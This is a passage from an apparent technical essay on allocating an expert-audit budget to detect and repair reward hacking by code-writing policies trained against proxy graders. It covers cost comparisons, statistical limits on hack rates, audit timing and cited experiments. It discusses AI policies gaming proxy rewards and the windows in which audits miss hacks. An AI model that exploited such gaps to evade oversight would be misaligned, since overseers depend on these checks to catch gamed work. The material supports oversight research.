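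Whether repairs are worth more than audits depends on how much the hacks have in common. At a 10% hack rate, random audits cost $100 for each hack they catch. If an engineer spends two hours, at a cost of $120, writing a test that blocks a particular trick, the test is cheaper than auditing once it catches two later hacks. If it catches 100, each catch costs $1.20. But if every hack is an unrelated bug, a new test may never catch another one. The developer could run 100 of the repair checks before training and see whether the ten or so hacks they find look alike. If the hacks share a trick, some of the audit money should move to repairs.

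This calculation changes if the proxy is a learned model. Ye and Benton's cheapest fine-tuning run began with 3,000 expert gradings, which would cost $30,000 at these prices. On this budget, the developer could afford to rewrite the proxy's instructions but not retrain it that way.

The developer can also choose what the expert reports. Wang budgets separately for each episode, each check of the final outcome and each *side audit*, which reveals one hidden fact that affects the outcome. In one class of tasks, the outcome depended on a combination of several such facts, and each fact had only an unreliable clue. If each clue has a correlation of 0.6 with its fact, four clues combined have a correlation of only 0.6⁴, or 0.13, with the outcome. The number of labels needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse of its square, so outcome labels are much less informative. With four facts,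 learning from outcomes alone required 87 times the budget of learning from side audits. An engineer who spends ten minutes on a program should therefore record which part is wrong as well as whether the program passes.

The three uses of checks overlap. After recording the result of a random check, the developer can also use it to correct the reward or write a test. They can estimate the overall hack rate from targeted audits only if they know each output's chance of selection. They also need new outputs to evaluate a repaired proxy, because the proxy will look better than it is on the outputs that guided the repair.

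### How many checks does a measurement take?

If a share h of accepted outputs are hacks, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for h gives the highest hack rate consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, that rate is about 3/n.

| Random checks that find no hacks | Upper limit on the hack rate | Cost at $10 a check |
|---|---|---|
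| 30 | 9.5% | $300 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $10,000 |

Even spending the whole budget on checks would not be enough to establish that fewer than one accepted output in 1,000 is a hack. If the check recognises only 80% of hacks, every upper limit on the hack rate is a quarter higher. Finding one hack in 300 checks, rather than none, raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

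The timing of the checks also matters. If the developer spreads the 300 checks over the run and finds no hacks, the 1% limit applies to the average over the run, not to the final policy. With 50 checks before training and 50 after every 2,000 programs, a clean batch shows only that the current hack rate is below about 6%. Each batch would almost certainly reveal a hack rate of 10%, but it would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a rate of 2%. To show that the final policy hacks less than 1% of the time, the developer would have to save all 300 checks for the end, leaving none to detect hacks during training.

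Measuring how well a graded proxy agrees with the expert takes more labels, about 1,000 in Ye and Benton's experiments. The standard error of a correlation ρ is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√n. If ρ is 0.3, that is 0.09 with 100 gradings and 0.03 with 1,000. Their grading prompts differed by about 0.1 in correlation, so 100 gradings would barely distinguish a good prompt from a poor one. They used only 100 at a time to watch for over-optimisation, because a large fall in the average score is easier to detect. One careful comparison of proxies would use the whole $10,000 budget, so the developer should run one only when the choice of proxy matters more than anything else the money could buy.

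### Following the errors as they change

A proxy can have a large average error and still need little checking. Arunkumar and colleagues tested one checker that used an outdated version of the access rules. By the end of training it scored explanations more than 0.3 points too low, but policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with an exact checker, because it mostly ranked explanations in the right order. They also tested a language-model judge that gave the starting policy 0.88 when the true score was 0.73. Training against this judge did no measurable harm, though they had informally expected the policy to exploit it. The judge ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time.

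A pilot sample should look for cases where the proxy scores a worse output above a better one, especially because of flaws the policy could exploit again on other problems. If the errors are random or unrelated, a few hundred checks may be enough to confirm that the proxy is usable, and the rest of the money is better spent elsewhere. If the policy can exploit one flaw on many problems, the developer should fix that flaw first and audit more heavily until new samples show that the fix has worked.

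A pilot can still miss a flaw that the policy isn't yet able to exploit. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3.5-mini against a checker that ignored irrelevant features, it lost only 0.017 points of true reward compared with exact training, too little to distinguish from zero. After they raised the model's initial score from 0.672 to 0.764, it lost 0.087 points with the same checker, so the more capable policy needed more oversight.

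*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes one way to revise a labelling plan while staying within budget. Data arrive in a stream, and the method aims to have used t/n of the budget by step t of n. As labels come in, it retrains its prediction model and changes which items it is likely to label next. In the worked example, the developer would have used about 200 of the 400 audits by the 5,000th program. Spreading audits evenly is only a starting point for a policy in training, since its worst hacks may appear late.

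Suppose that at the halfway point, half of the accepted programs handle files and have a hack rate of 18%, while the other half do arithmetic and have a hack rate of 2%. Auditing file-handling programs would then catch nine times as many hacks per dollar, so most of the audits should go there. The measurement sample should shift less toward those programs. *Neyman allocation*, a standard rule in survey sampling, divides checks between equally large groups in proportion to their standard deviations, here 0.38 and 0.14. File-handling programs would get 73% of the checks, and arithmetic programs would get the other 27% because a new kind of hack could still appear there.

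These revisions are useful only if the results arrive in time. Shlegeris distinguishes between getting too few labels and getting them too late. One engineer needs more than eight hours to complete a batch of 50 checks. If the policy writes 2,000 programs an hour, training will have ended before the engineer finishes the first batch. Five engineers could finish it in 100 minutes for the same $500, but the developer would still have to pause training to act on what they found.
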